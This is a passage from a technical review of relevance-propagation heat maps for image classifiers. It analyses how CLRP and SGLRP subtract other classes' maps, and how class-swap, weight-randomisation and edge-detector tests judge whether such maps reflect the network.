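The amount of blending depends on the size of the grid. In ResNet-50, a deeper network with skip connections, the last convolutional layers work on only 7 × 7 positions, so a few overlapping 3 × 3 filters can span most of the grid. Sixt and colleagues observed considerable convergence across the whole image there. They also found that the fully connected layers could change only the coarse local scaling of a map, as the approximation above predicts.

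Zheng and colleagues dispute that rank-one convergence explains the insensitivity. They read it as implying that no change to the upper weights can affect the map. To test this, they deleted weights, keeping only 0.25 per cent of the inputs of a fully connected layer and the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content. Randomizing the weights had damaged them far less. They add that guided backpropagation is just as insensitive, although its matrices contain negative weights and the theorem does not apply to it.

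The second objection limits the theorem's scope but does not affect the $z^+$ rule. The deletion test is weaker evidence, because convergence in a convolutional network is mostly local. VGG16's first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs, and 0.25 per cent of that is about 63. If relevance enters the convolutional layers at 63 points or fewer, many positions receive none, so parts of the picture should go missing even if the pattern beneath each position is completely fixed. Deleting most of a filter also removes the overlap the theorem depends on.

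Another of their experiments supports convergence. They propagated relevance once from the most active 10 per cent of a layer's units and once from the least active 10 per cent of those that had fired. The results differed noticeably when propagation started from low layers, but both converged to the ordinary map when it started from high layers, even though the two starting sets shared no units.

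The degree of convergence within a single position is less certain. Gibaru and Nyiri traced relevance in VGG16 for 200 photographs of cats and dogs and found that relevance reaches the head and the body through largely different feature maps. Feature maps with distinct targets could preserve class differences finer than the grid, unless the maps are just active in different places. Any such differences must be small compared with what all classes share, because the pixels rank in nearly the same order for the first and second class.

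## Mathematical analysis: what CLRP and SGLRP change

If the maps for different classes are nearly identical, an obvious remedy is to subtract what they have in common. CLRP and SGLRP both do this by putting positive relevance on the target class's output unit and negative relevance on other output units, then running the ordinary backward pass. As *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* notes, they differ from LRP only in the relevance assigned to the output units before propagation begins.

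### CLRP: subtracting a map for "non-zebra"

Gu and colleagues observed that the pixels distinctive of a class receive more relevance in its own map than in the maps of other classes. They therefore compute two maps, the usual one for the target ("zebra") and a dual map for its opposite ("non-zebra"). CLRP is the difference, with negative values set to zero:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

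Both maps distribute the score $y^t$ of the target class $t$, so their totals match. Gu and colleagues wanted to avoid rescaling each map by its largest value before subtracting, because that value may come from a single noisy pixel.

CLRP has two ways to model the opposite class. CLRP1 spreads the score evenly over all the other output units. CLRP2 keeps the target's output unit and reverses the sign of all its weights, so that the $z^+$ rule sends relevance to the hidden units that counted against the target. Suppose a zebra unit receives +6 from a stripe detector, +4 from a body detector and −2 from a trunk detector, for a score of 8. The ordinary pass gives 4.8 to the stripe detector and 3.2 to the body detector, and the dual pass gives all 8 to the trunk detector. CLRP2 would be useless with the original proportional rule, because reversing every weight flips the sign of both the numerator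 and the denominator, so the two maps would be identical and cancel.

CLRP2 also works for hidden units, which have no set of competing classes. Gu and colleagues applied it to the eight hidden units whose LRP maps of the toyshop photograph had been almost identical. The new maps highlighted different toys, including a lion, a gorilla, a monkey and a panda, although two of the eight highlighted the same tiger.

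Iwana and colleagues define CLRP using the even spread of CLRP1. With $N$ classes, the target unit starts with relevance $y^t$ and each other unit with $-y^t/(N-1)$.

### SGLRP: weighting the other classes by probability

Iwana and colleagues consider this fixed penalty arbitrary, since it treats a class that is plainly in the picture like one that is not. They start instead from the gradient of the target's softmax probability with respect to each class score:

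$$\frac{\partial p^t}{\partial y^n} = \begin{cases} p^t(1-p^t) & \text{if } n = t \\ -\,p^t p^n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The more probable another class is, the larger its negative value. For three classes with the probabilities 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 and a target score of 6, the starting signals are:

| | Target | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CLRP | 6 | −3 | −3 |
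| SGLRP | 0.21 | −0.175 | −0.035 |
| SGLRP, rescaled | 6 | −5 | −1 |

Iwana and colleagues clip negative pixel values and divide each map by its maximum before displaying it, so only the proportions of the signal affect the displayed map. The last row is therefore the fair comparison with CLRP.

Every step of the backward pass multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix, so it makes no difference whether one subtracts relevance at the output or subtracts finished maps. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, prove this for all linear propagation rules. Let $m^n$ be the map that one point of relevance on class $n$ would produce. Apart from an overall factor, both variants then have the form

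$$\max\Big(0,\; m^t - \sum_{n \neq t} \alpha_n\, m^n\Big)$$

with $\alpha_n = 1/(N-1)$ for CLRP and $\alpha_n = p^n/(1-p^t)$ for SGLRP. In both cases the weights add up to one. The variants subtract equally much and differ only in how they divide the penalty among the other classes.

*EVO-LRP* (2025) does nearly the same as CLRP. It isolates class-specific relevance by subtracting the average map of all classes, including the target. If every class starts with the same amount of relevance, including the target in the average only multiplies the result by $(N-1)/N$, which is 0.999 for ImageNet.

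The starting signals of CLRP and SGLRP both sum to zero. If the network conserves relevance and biases are ignored, the pixel values before clipping also sum to zero. Clipping the negative values therefore discards half of the map's absolute relevance, whatever the image. The remaining values no longer add up to the class score, so a pixel value of 0.3 no longer represents 0.3 points of that score.

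### Shared features cancel

Suppose that a picture shows a zebra and an elephant, and that stripes, body and trunk contribute (2, 6, 0) to the zebra score and (0, 6, 2) to the elephant score. Both scores are 8. With only these two classes, CLRP and SGLRP give the same result up to scale:

$$(2, 6, 0) - (0, 6, 2) = (2, 0, -2) \;\longrightarrow\; (2, 0, 0)$$

The body has vanished from the zebra map, although it supplied three quarters of the zebra score.

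Whether this is a fault depends on what the map is meant to explain. Removing the body would lower both scores by 6 and leave both probabilities at one half, so the body explains the score but not the choice between the two animals. Iwana and colleagues argue against LRP using a small network with a similar layout, where LRP ranks a shared unit first even though another unit separates the classes. Wang and Wang argue more generally that, in a linear classifier, adding the same amount to one feature's weight for every class changes no probability but changes that feature's contribution to every score. Only a comparison between classes is unaffected by this.

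They also give an example with Grad-CAM, in which a network classified a bird as a northern fulmar with probability 0.731 and as a black-footed albatross with probability 0.221. Blurring the areas Grad-CAM marked as negative for "albatross" should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell to 0.013. When they subtracted the other classes' maps, weighted by probability, from the albatross map and blurred the negative areas of the result, the albatross probability rose to 0.835.

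With more than two classes, the amount of a shared feature that survives depends on the weights. Add a third class, "truck", with a score of 5 that comes entirely from the road in the picture. The probabilities are then about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the zebra maps before clipping are as follows, with SGLRP rescaled to start at 8:

| | Stripes | Body | Trunk | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
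| CLRP | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| SGLRP | 2 | 0.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 |

CLRP assigns half of its penalty to the truck, so half of the body's relevance remains. SGLRP assigns about 95 per cent to the elephant, which removes nearly all of the body's relevance. This is consistent with *Empowering CAM-Based Methods*, which reports that both variants often remove important parts of the target and that SGLRP in particular may mark the whole object as negative.

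Unlike CLRP1, CLRP2 produces no cancellation in the last hidden layer, because a hidden unit cannot have both a positive and a negative weight to the same output. Cancellation happens closer to the input, where units with positive weights to the zebra output and units with negative weights to it depend on the same pixels. Gu and colleagues nevertheless found that CLRP1 and CLRP2 located objects about equally well on VGG16.

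### Comparing shares instead of points

Cancellation can remove evidence that supports the target class more than the other class, as well as evidence that supports both equally. Suppose the zebra score is 10, with 6 points from the body and 4 from stripes, while the elephant score is 5, all from the body. The body contributes more to "zebra" than to "elephant". But both variants give the two classes equal and opposite amounts of relevance, so the elephant's map also distributes 10 points, all to the body. Subtracting the elephant's map from the zebra's gives 6 − 10 = −4 for the body and +4 for stripes.

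This happens because the variants compare how each class divides its relevance rather than how many points each feature contributes. An object can turn negative as a whole if the competing class puts a larger share of its relevance on it than the target class does. The positive values then fall elsewhere in the image, since the total must be zero.

Wang and Wang argue that Iwana and colleagues do not sufficiently justify using the softmax gradient as initial relevance. The example suggests one reason for this objection. An LRP map normally distributes the score of its class, so by the chain rule one would multiply each gradient by the corresponding score. Wang and Wang's weighted contrast does this, in effect, by subtracting complete maps. It gives the body 6 − 5 = +1, which still shows that the body favours the zebra. But its starting signal no longer sums to zero, and it still shrinks the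 body's contribution from 6 points to 1.

### Equal and unequal penalties

Iwana and colleagues use a network with three classes to show what goes wrong with the equal penalty. One hidden unit is strongly connected to the target, but the penalties from the two other classes reduce its relevance to zero, and the map assigns relevance to the wrong input pixel. The following numbers reproduce the effect. The target gets its 6 points of relevance from unit A (4) and unit B (2). Class X gets all its relevance from unit A, and class Y gets a third from unit A and the rest from unit C.

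| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| CLRP, penalties of 3 and 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| SGLRP, penalties of 1 for X and 5 for Y | 1.3 | 2 | −3.3 |
| SGLRP, penalties of 5 for X and 1 for Y | −1.3 | 2 | −0.7 |

SGLRP's unequal weights restore part of A's relevance if the likelier competitor depends on A less, but reduce it below its CLRP value if that competitor depends on A more. SGLRP subtracts as much relevance in total as CLRP, so it cannot prevent this kind of loss in general.

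SGLRP's main advantage is that it removes the objects that compete with the target in a given picture. With 1,000 classes, CLRP assigns each competitor about a thousandth of the penalty, even one that is clearly visible. CLRP can still suppress an elephant in a zebra map, but only because the zebra's map puts less relevance on the elephant than the average map does. SGLRP penalizes the elephant directly. In examples from Iwana and colleagues, it removed almost all of the spider from a map for "spider web", and the guitars and a chair from a map for "banjo".

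The difference also matters for similar classes. ImageNet has about 60 classes of birds, so CLRP directs only about 6 per cent of its penalty for a water ouzel at other birds. Iwana and colleagues found that CLRP had more difficulty than SGLRP with similar classes, and Gu and colleagues concede that their maps for such classes remain similar. This happens because CLRP subtracts nearly the same average for two bird species, with 998 of the 999 terms identical. Any similarity between the original maps therefore carries over to the results.

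An equal penalty has much less effect on Grad-CAM. On a classifier for 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that subtracting the average map of the other 199 left Grad-CAM almost unchanged. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, obtained the same result and attributed it to the small scaling factor, 1/199. The factor cannot be the whole reason, because it multiplies a sum of 199 maps. Wang and Wang's other explanation, that positive and negative values cancel across classes, is more convincing. These Grad-CAM maps contain negative values because they were computed without the final ReLU. Maps from the $z^+$ rule have no negative values, so their average stays as large as the target's map, and subtracting it removes most of that map.

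### When the network is confident

With class probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, SGLRP starts from 0.0099, −0.00891 and −0.00099. Nine tenths of the penalty falls on the second most probable class, which is often similar to the first, such as another breed of dog. The map then shows mainly what separates the two breeds, and features common to dogs tend to disappear even though they were necessary for the classification.

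The target's starting relevance, $p^t(1-p^t)$, peaks at 0.25 when $p^t = 0.5$ and approaches zero as the network becomes certain. Dividing the map by its maximum hides this saturation of the softmax gradient. In single-precision arithmetic, $p^t$ rounds to exactly one when the target's logit exceeds all others by about 17. The target then starts with no relevance, and clipping would leave an empty map.

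The weight $p^n/(1-p^t)$ depends only on how the other classes compare with one another, so confidence in the target does not by itself concentrate the penalty. With the target listed first, probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001 put nine tenths of the penalty on the second class, and so do probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. After rescaling, the starting signal is the same in both cases, so a rescaled SGLRP map does not show whether the network was nearly certain or nearly undecided.

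When two classes hold almost all the probability, each is the other's main competitor. Their maps before clipping are close to $m^1 - m^2$ and $m^2 - m^1$, which are negatives of each other. Eriksson and colleagues saw this with Grad-CAM on images whose second class had a probability above 0.1. Contrasting each class with only its strongest competitor gave exact inverses, and softmax weighting gave almost complementary maps. After clipping, two maps that are negatives of each other never overlap, however little the original maps differed. A visible difference between the SGLRP maps for two such classes is therefore no evidence that the method works, which depends on whether the remaining relevance falls in the right places.

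### Where the subtraction fails

Iwana and colleagues report that SGLRP does poorly on two kinds of picture and say that CLRP's results are consistent with this. One is a picture that the target object fills completely. The zero sum probably explains why SGLRP does poorly here. If every pixel belongs to the object, the positive and negative values must balance within it, so the method marks part of the object as counter-evidence, and clipping then blanks that part.

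The other is a picture in which the target is a minor element, such as chocolate sauce. Iwana and colleagues explain that the other classes overwhelm the target. This can happen only at individual pixels, because the totals always balance. If "chocolate sauce" has a probability of 0.02 and the main dish has one of 0.9, the dish receives 92 per cent of the penalty. The sauce survives only where its own map assigns a larger share of relevance than the weighted average of the other classes' maps does, a condition that is hard to satisfy when the maps are nearly identical.

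### Edges survive the subtraction

Neither variant alters the propagation kernel, the fixed matrix that carries relevance from the last hidden layer to the pixels. Gu and colleagues write that the subtraction cancels the common parts of the two maps. This removes many edges, such as those in a background to which both classes give the same relevance, but it does not change how the remaining relevance is distributed within a region.

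Suppose a picture shows a zebra on the left and an elephant on the right, and the kernel sends 80 per cent of the relevance on each side to the animal's outline and 20 per cent to its interior. For "zebra", 6 of 10 points of relevance go to the left and 4 to the right. For "elephant", the split is reversed.

| | Zebra outline | Zebra interior | Elephant outline | Elephant interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
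| LRP for "zebra" | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| LRP for "elephant" | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Difference | 1.6 | 0.4 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Clipped and divided by the maximum | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction removes the elephant, which is an improvement, but the outline of the zebra is still four times as bright as its interior, as in the LRP map. A pixel also stays at zero after the subtraction if it receives nothing from the kernel for any class because only inactive units lie above it. If the kernel acts approximately as a fixed pattern of pixels under each position of the last convolutional layer, the subtraction can only change the strength and sign of these patterns. The effective resolution then remains a few cells of the coarse grid, even though the result looks like a sharp drawing of the zebra.

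This is an inference from the published definitions and the kernel analysis; Gu, Iwana and their colleagues do not report it. In a related warning, Wang and Wang write that pixel-level maps tend to show textures and silhouettes, so a simple silhouette detector would do very well in a visual comparison. They add that changes due to contrast are almost invisible in these maps because information from the input image dominates, and they rely mainly on measurements.

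### Small differences scaled up

If the kernel had rank one, every class would have the same map, $u$, and both variants would compute $u - u = 0$, an empty map. Everything visible in a CLRP or SGLRP map therefore comes from the kernel's departure from rank one. This too follows from the zero sum rather than from any published experiment. The departure may be very small, but dividing the map by its maximum makes it bright.

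In the earlier example with two units per layer, the first unit's share differed by 2.7 percentage points between two classes after three layers. The contrastive map for the first class is (0.027, −0.027), which becomes (1, 0) after clipping and rescaling. After ten layers the gap would be about 0.0006 percentage points, but the displayed map would still be (1, 0).

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt and colleagues computed $z^+$ maps on VGG16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from one photograph and scaled both to the range 0 to 1. The L1 norm of the difference, a measure of its overall size, was 0.000371, and the colour scale of their difference map reaches only about 0.005. If the largest differences are about that size, rescaling them to 1 would multiply them by about 200. Sixt and colleagues say that CLRP's results resemble this difference map and that the underlying convergence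 remains unresolved.

A small difference between two maps can still be informative. Gibaru and Nyiri measured conservation errors of at most two parts in ten million for the $z^+$ rule on VGG16, so differences of this size are unlikely to be rounding noise. Gu and colleagues' zebra and elephant maps also fall on the right animals. It is less clear how sensitive the difference is to small changes in the image. Gibaru and Nyiri found that barely perceptible noise, with a standard deviation of 0.00001, changed $z^+$ maps by a median of 0.06 per cent. That is a small change to one LRP map, but it could be a noticeable fraction of a small difference between two. Much of the change probably cancels, because both classes share the kernel that the noise disturbs.

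Further mixing would eventually make the subtraction fail too. In the two-unit example, every contrastive map is a multiple of (1, −1), so only two displayed maps are possible, (1, 0) and (0, 1). With more units and enough layers, the remainder for every class would tend towards one fixed picture or its negative. Sixt and colleagues make a similar prediction for contrastive excitation backpropagation, an earlier method that also reverses the last layer's weights. They expect its maps to become insensitive to the class again with more fully connected layers. VGG16 has not reached that point, since the eight hidden units in the toyshop picture yielded several distinct maps.

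## Tests that swap the class, randomise the weights or compare with an edge detector

According to the algebra, a $z^+$ map should follow edges and hardly depend on the class. Researchers have tested this in several ways. In a class swap, they keep the picture and the network and change only the class, so any change in the map must come from that swap. In a randomisation test, they replace trained weights with random numbers. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend much on their trained values. Researchers also use an edge detector as a baseline, because it draws the outlines in a photograph without any network. If a heat map performs no better than this drawing, its performance is no evidence that it reflects the network.

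Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than failing it, because pure noise, generated anew for every map, would pass both the class swap and the randomisation test.

### Swapping the class

Gu and colleagues tested class swaps on photographs that show zebras and elephants together, where the maps for the two classes should highlight different places. On VGG16, the LRP maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were the same, and each showed both animals. CLRP1 and CLRP2 marked only the animal named by the class, even where herds of zebras and elephants mingled. Gu and colleagues report that, across many pictures with several objects, CLRP maps always changed with the class but did not always make sense. They suspect this is partly because VGG16 learned to give each picture a single label.

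Most ImageNet photographs contain only one kind of object, so a map that always shows that object looks correct. Sixt and colleagues suggest this as one reason why so few people had noticed the problem.

Gibaru and Nyiri found a rank correlation of 0.76 between the Gradient × Input maps of the two most probable classes, against 1.00 for the $z^+$ rule. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel value by the gradient of the class score, and on VGG16 it gives the same map as the original proportional rule. By the definition of rank correlation, a pixel typically moves by about 20 per cent of the length of the ranking when the class changes if the correlation is 0.76, and by less than 3 per cent if it rounds to 1.00. Between two unrelated rankings, the typical shift would be about 41 per cent.

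Gibaru and Nyiri ranked the pixels by absolute value, so a pixel that counts for one class and equally strongly against the other keeps its rank when the class is swapped. This does not affect the $z^+$ rule, whose maps have only one sign, but it may hide some of the class dependence of Gradient × Input, whose maps are about half negative. However, a map that changes with the class is not necessarily good. In the same study, Gradient × Input was barely more faithful than a random map.

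Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 photographs. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. For patches $a$ and $b$ with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, variances $v_a$ and $v_b$, and covariance $v_{ab}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\,\bar a\,\bar b}{C_1 + \bar a^2 + \bar b^2} \times \frac{C_2 + 2\,v_{ab}}{C_2 + v_a + v_b}$$

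where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. Identical patches score 1. The $z^+$ rule and the other rules whose kernels approach rank one scored very close to 1, while the remaining methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Since the second class was random, a likeness between the two classes is unlikely to explain this result.

Neither study scored CLRP or SGLRP. A low similarity score would be weak evidence for either method, because rescaling magnifies even tiny differences. Gu and colleagues' pictures are better evidence because they show where the relevance left after subtraction falls.

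### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps from the output down to the first layer. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. This procedure, cascading randomisation, became the standard version of the test. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, and got similar results.

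The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In a network trained to estimate a child's age from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map after all the weights were randomised.

Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the maps of both guided methods unchanged when the early layers were random. The published curves therefore exaggerate the failure, but it still occurred in Sixt and colleagues' own test, where the guided backpropagation map stayed identical after they randomised the last layer.

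Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can reach more than 95 per cent accuracy on its training pictures by memorising them, but it performs no better than chance on new ones. A map that explains how pictures relate to their labels should differ between this network and a normally trained one. The gradient maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance across most of the digit.

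Grad-CAM does not pass on every measure. By SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two guided methods that failed, probably because its maps are coarse. The last convolutional layer of Inception v3 has only 8 × 8 cells for a picture 299 pixels wide, so each cell is about 37 pixels wide, whereas Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM in windows 5 pixels wide. An enlarged Grad-CAM map is almost flat inside such a window. Both variances and the covariance are then close to zero, so the second factor of the SSIM formula approaches $C_2/C_2 = 1$, even if the two maps highlight different parts of the picture.

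The test result also depends on whether signs are included. Under cascading randomisation, the shape of a bird remained visible in the maps of Gradient × Input and of integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. The rank correlation with the original maps remained high for absolute values, but with signs included it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues explain that both methods multiply by the input, and a picture's structure is still recognisable after it is multiplied by random numbers. LRP does something similar, since it multiplies by each unit's activation when calculating that unit's share of relevance.

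The 2018 paper contains only one small experiment on LRP, using handwritten digits. The experiment used the $\epsilon$ rule, which adds a small stabilising term to the denominator of the original proportional rule and behaves much like Gradient × Input. The paper therefore provides no direct evidence about the $z^+$ rule, which CLRP and SGLRP rely on.

### LRP under randomisation

Sixt and colleagues filled this gap by randomising the weights of VGG16 from the last layer to the first and measuring the SSIM between the original and new maps. For the $z^+$ rule, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after they had randomised convolutional layers as well as the fully connected ones. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50.

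Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole $z^+$ map, because the map takes the sign of the class score and random weights can make that score negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity score. This favours a finding of similarity, but it is reasonable if one cares about where the relevance lies, since reversing the sign leaves the pattern unchanged.

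They also devised a test that leaves the weights unchanged. It separately propagates two sets of random relevance values down from a high layer and measures the cosine of the angle between the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In that case, the layers in between have erased the difference between the starting signals. With five random vectors for each of 200 pictures, the cosine converged to at least 0.99 for every modified propagation rule they tested except the original proportional rule and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance mix. Even in a network of six layers, the median cosine for the $z^+$ rule exceeded 0.999999.

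This is stronger evidence than cascading randomisation because only the starting signal changes, as in a class swap, while the activations and the kernel stay as they were in the trained network. But the result does not apply directly to the contrastive variants. Random starting values rarely sum to zero, so the pattern shared by all starting signals dominates both results. The CLRP and SGLRP signals do sum to zero, which cancels most of that pattern and leaves a remainder that has little effect on the cosine.

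Sixt and colleagues judged CLRP by its resemblance to a map of the difference between two classes, and did not run the randomisation test on it. CLRP would probably do better on that test than plain LRP, because it displays only the difference between the target's relevance and that of the other classes, and new weights in the last layer would change this difference. A pass would therefore show that CLRP depends on the last layer, but not that it had lost its edge emphasis.

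### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defend LRP against the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They first point out that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do poorly on it, but clearly outperform the gradient, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients in a test that blurs the regions each map ranks highest and measures the effect on the network's output.

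Their first objection concerns noise. They prove that, if the covariance of the two maps is not negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when that covariance is zero, as it is for unrelated noise. Suppose a method's maps consist of a fixed edge drawing plus noise, with the drawing supplying 20 per cent of the variance. If randomising the weights changes only the noise, then with both variances at 1 the covariance is 0.2, and the second factor of SSIM is about 0.2. The method appears to pass, although the only structured part of its map has not changed. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so this effect may explain part of their good score. Rescaling the maps before comparing them does not remove it.

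The second objection is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If the intact layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random. A faithful map must assign such a pixel almost no relevance in both cases, and this alone makes the maps similar. Binder and colleagues kept VGG16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomised everything above it. In their LRP maps, the outline of a fish, the contours of fingers and a golf flagstick stood out before and after randomisation, while a lake, skin and grass stayed faint.

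They then explained the summed activations of layer 12, which involve no class, and the map again resembled the others. Uniform surfaces had already lost most of their relevance at this layer. Binder and colleagues take this as a reason not to penalise LRP for the similarity, but it also confirms the critics' point that much of such a map is not specific to the class.

Skip connections also make randomisation tests harder to interpret. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained significantly correlated with the original ones, because the skip connection carried the signal around the random layer. The network had changed only in part, so a map that changed completely would misrepresent it.

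These arguments show that the test is a poor way of ranking methods, but not that the $z^+$ rule is sound. They justify some similarity between the maps, chiefly in areas to which the lower layers do not respond. A trained classifier and a random one should still divide relevance differently among the pixels that do excite those layers, and an SSIM close to 1 leaves little room for such a difference. Binder and colleagues' VGG16 pictures also come from a mixture of rules, with the original proportional rule in the fully connected layers, so they do not show how the $z^+$ rule behaves when applied throughout. Neither objection to the test applies to the class swap, since it involves no random weights and the $z^+$ maps score high rather than low.

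Binder and colleagues also collect earlier criticisms of the weight-randomisation test. Integrated gradients passes only if one keeps the signs of its values, and the same method can pass on one task or network and fail on another. They do not dispute that a good explanation should depend on the weights.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies cascading randomisation to the maps of its own image classifier, but replaces SSIM with rank and Pearson correlations. It interprets the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low similarity is not enough to show this, because noisy maps would also have low correlations.

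### An edge detector as a competitor

Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector on the same photographs and found some of them strikingly similar. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output, as measured by SSIM, and their maps also barely changed under randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied the photograph by the edge detector's output, leaving only the edges. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced much the same maps for this picture as for the full photograph.

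A map that resembles an edge detector's output can mislead people because edges often outline the object the network recognised. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a map for "bird" readily accepts it as the reason for the classification, even though an edge detector would draw the same outline for any class.

In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) compared an edge detector with explanation methods. They blurred each photograph completely, then restored the pixels that a map ranked highest and gave the result to the classifier. As they restored more pixels, they tracked the classifier's accuracy and the probability of the original class, relative to the unblurred photograph. They measured how much they had restored by the size of the compressed image file rather than the number of pixels, because a few pixels along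 the edges of a cat can convey more information than the same number from a patch of fur. The table gives the area under each curve, where higher is better.

| Map | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, probability | Inception, accuracy | Inception, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.724 | 0.703 |
| Edge detector | 0.552 | 0.473 | 0.514 | 0.403 |
| Gradient | 0.532 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.480 |
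| Random | 0.473 | 0.445 | 0.401 | 0.278 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.392 | 0.315 | 0.409 | 0.298 |

The edge detector had no access to the network, yet it beat Gradient × Input on all four measures and the plain gradient on one. It did far worse than Grad-CAM. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the edge detector typically does well only when a single object fills most of the picture, because nearly all the edges then belong to it. In a photograph of two terriers with much of the background visible, the edge detector selected more of the background than of the dogs.

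They did not test LRP, but the comparison helps in interpreting LRP results. On pictures dominated by one object, a method that strongly emphasises edges can score fairly well without any information about the class. To show that an LRP map contributes more than edge emphasis, one would have to compare it with an edge detector on the same pictures, preferably ones with several objects or a cluttered background.

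### Counting edges as a merit

Other researchers treat agreement with edges as a virtue. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, report an Edge Alignment Score in which higher is better. Let $e_p$ be the strength of the image edge at pixel $p$, computed from differences in brightness or colour between neighbouring pixels, and let $s_p$ be the corresponding strength of the change in the heat map. The score is

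$$\mathrm{EAS} = \frac{\sum_p s_p\, e_p}{\sum_p s_p + 10^{-12}}$$

This is the average edge strength where the heat map changes. The tiny constant prevents division by zero when the map is blank. The idea is that a good map should change at the boundaries of objects, while a noisy one also changes in flat areas.

The row of eight pixels used earlier, with brightness 0 on the left half and 1 on the right, shows what the formula rewards. Taking the difference between each pixel and its right-hand neighbour, one gets:

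| Heat map | Values | Edge Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance under the $z^+$ rule | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0.5 |
| Relevance under the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule | 0 0 ½ ½ ½ ½ 0 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the photograph | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| Dark half only | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |

A copy of the photograph gets the maximum score, although no network produced it. So does a map that highlights only the dark half, even if the object is the bright half. The $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ map puts all its relevance around the edge but scores zero, because its values change two pixels away from the edge on either side. The score therefore measures whether the borders of highlighted areas coincide with image edges, which is different from edge emphasis. A good score can indicate fine spatial detail, but it cannot show that the detail is related to the class.

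Zhang and colleagues use a second measure that also favours heat maps that change at edges. It penalises changes in the heat map but multiplies the penalty by $e^{-10 e_p}$, so less than 1 per cent of the penalty remains at an edge of strength $e_p = 0.5$. They caution that no single metric proves the quality of an explanation, and they also delete highly ranked pixels to see whether the class score falls. Their comparison covers guided backpropagation and several gradient-based methods but not LRP or Grad-CAM.

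### When an edge is evidence

The outline of a volcano is an edge that it is plausibly correct to mark as relevant. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease as another case where local, low-level features may be enough, because they predict the disease and the scan contains no competing object. Even a map that ignores the upper layers might then highlight the right places.

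Photographs of animals give more reason to doubt heatmaps that emphasise edges. Sixt and colleagues cite work by Geirhos and others, who found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, and classify a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Yet the propagation rules that Sixt and colleagues examined tend to highlight contours. If the fur or skin determined the classification, a heatmap with a bright outline and a dark interior shows the evidence in the wrong place, even if the outline fits the animal well.

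An example from Kapishnikov and colleagues shows that a map can highlight the same edges whether or not it distinguishes between classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the gradient highlighted the edges of both animals regardless of the class. With integrated gradients for "cat", individual pixel values were both positive and negative, but their sum was positive over the cat and negative over the dog. The signs carried the class information, and a picture of edge strength does not show them. A $z^+$ map has no negative values. CLRP and SGLRP restore the signs by subtraction, then discard the negative values.

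A map may overlap with edges because the model used them as evidence or because the method itself emphasises edges, so a useful test would compare the overlap across several classes for the same picture. Overlap that stays the same for every class would suggest edge emphasis, while overlap that moves from one object to another would be more likely to reflect evidence. No published study appears to have measured edge overlap directly for LRP, CLRP or SGLRP, with or without this comparison. The claim that their maps follow edges rests on the mathematics, visual inspection and tests of related methods such as guided backpropagation.

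## Localisation and pixel-removal tests

A map can change with the class and still mark the wrong places, so localisation tests compare it with a hand-drawn box or outline around the object. Pixel-removal tests measure faithfulness, which is how well the map's ranking of pixels matches their effect on the network's output. These tests hide or restore pixels in ranked order and record how the output changes. CLRP and SGLRP locate objects better than plain LRP, but a study that ran several removal tests on all three found both variants less faithful than plain LRP.

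### Pointing at the object

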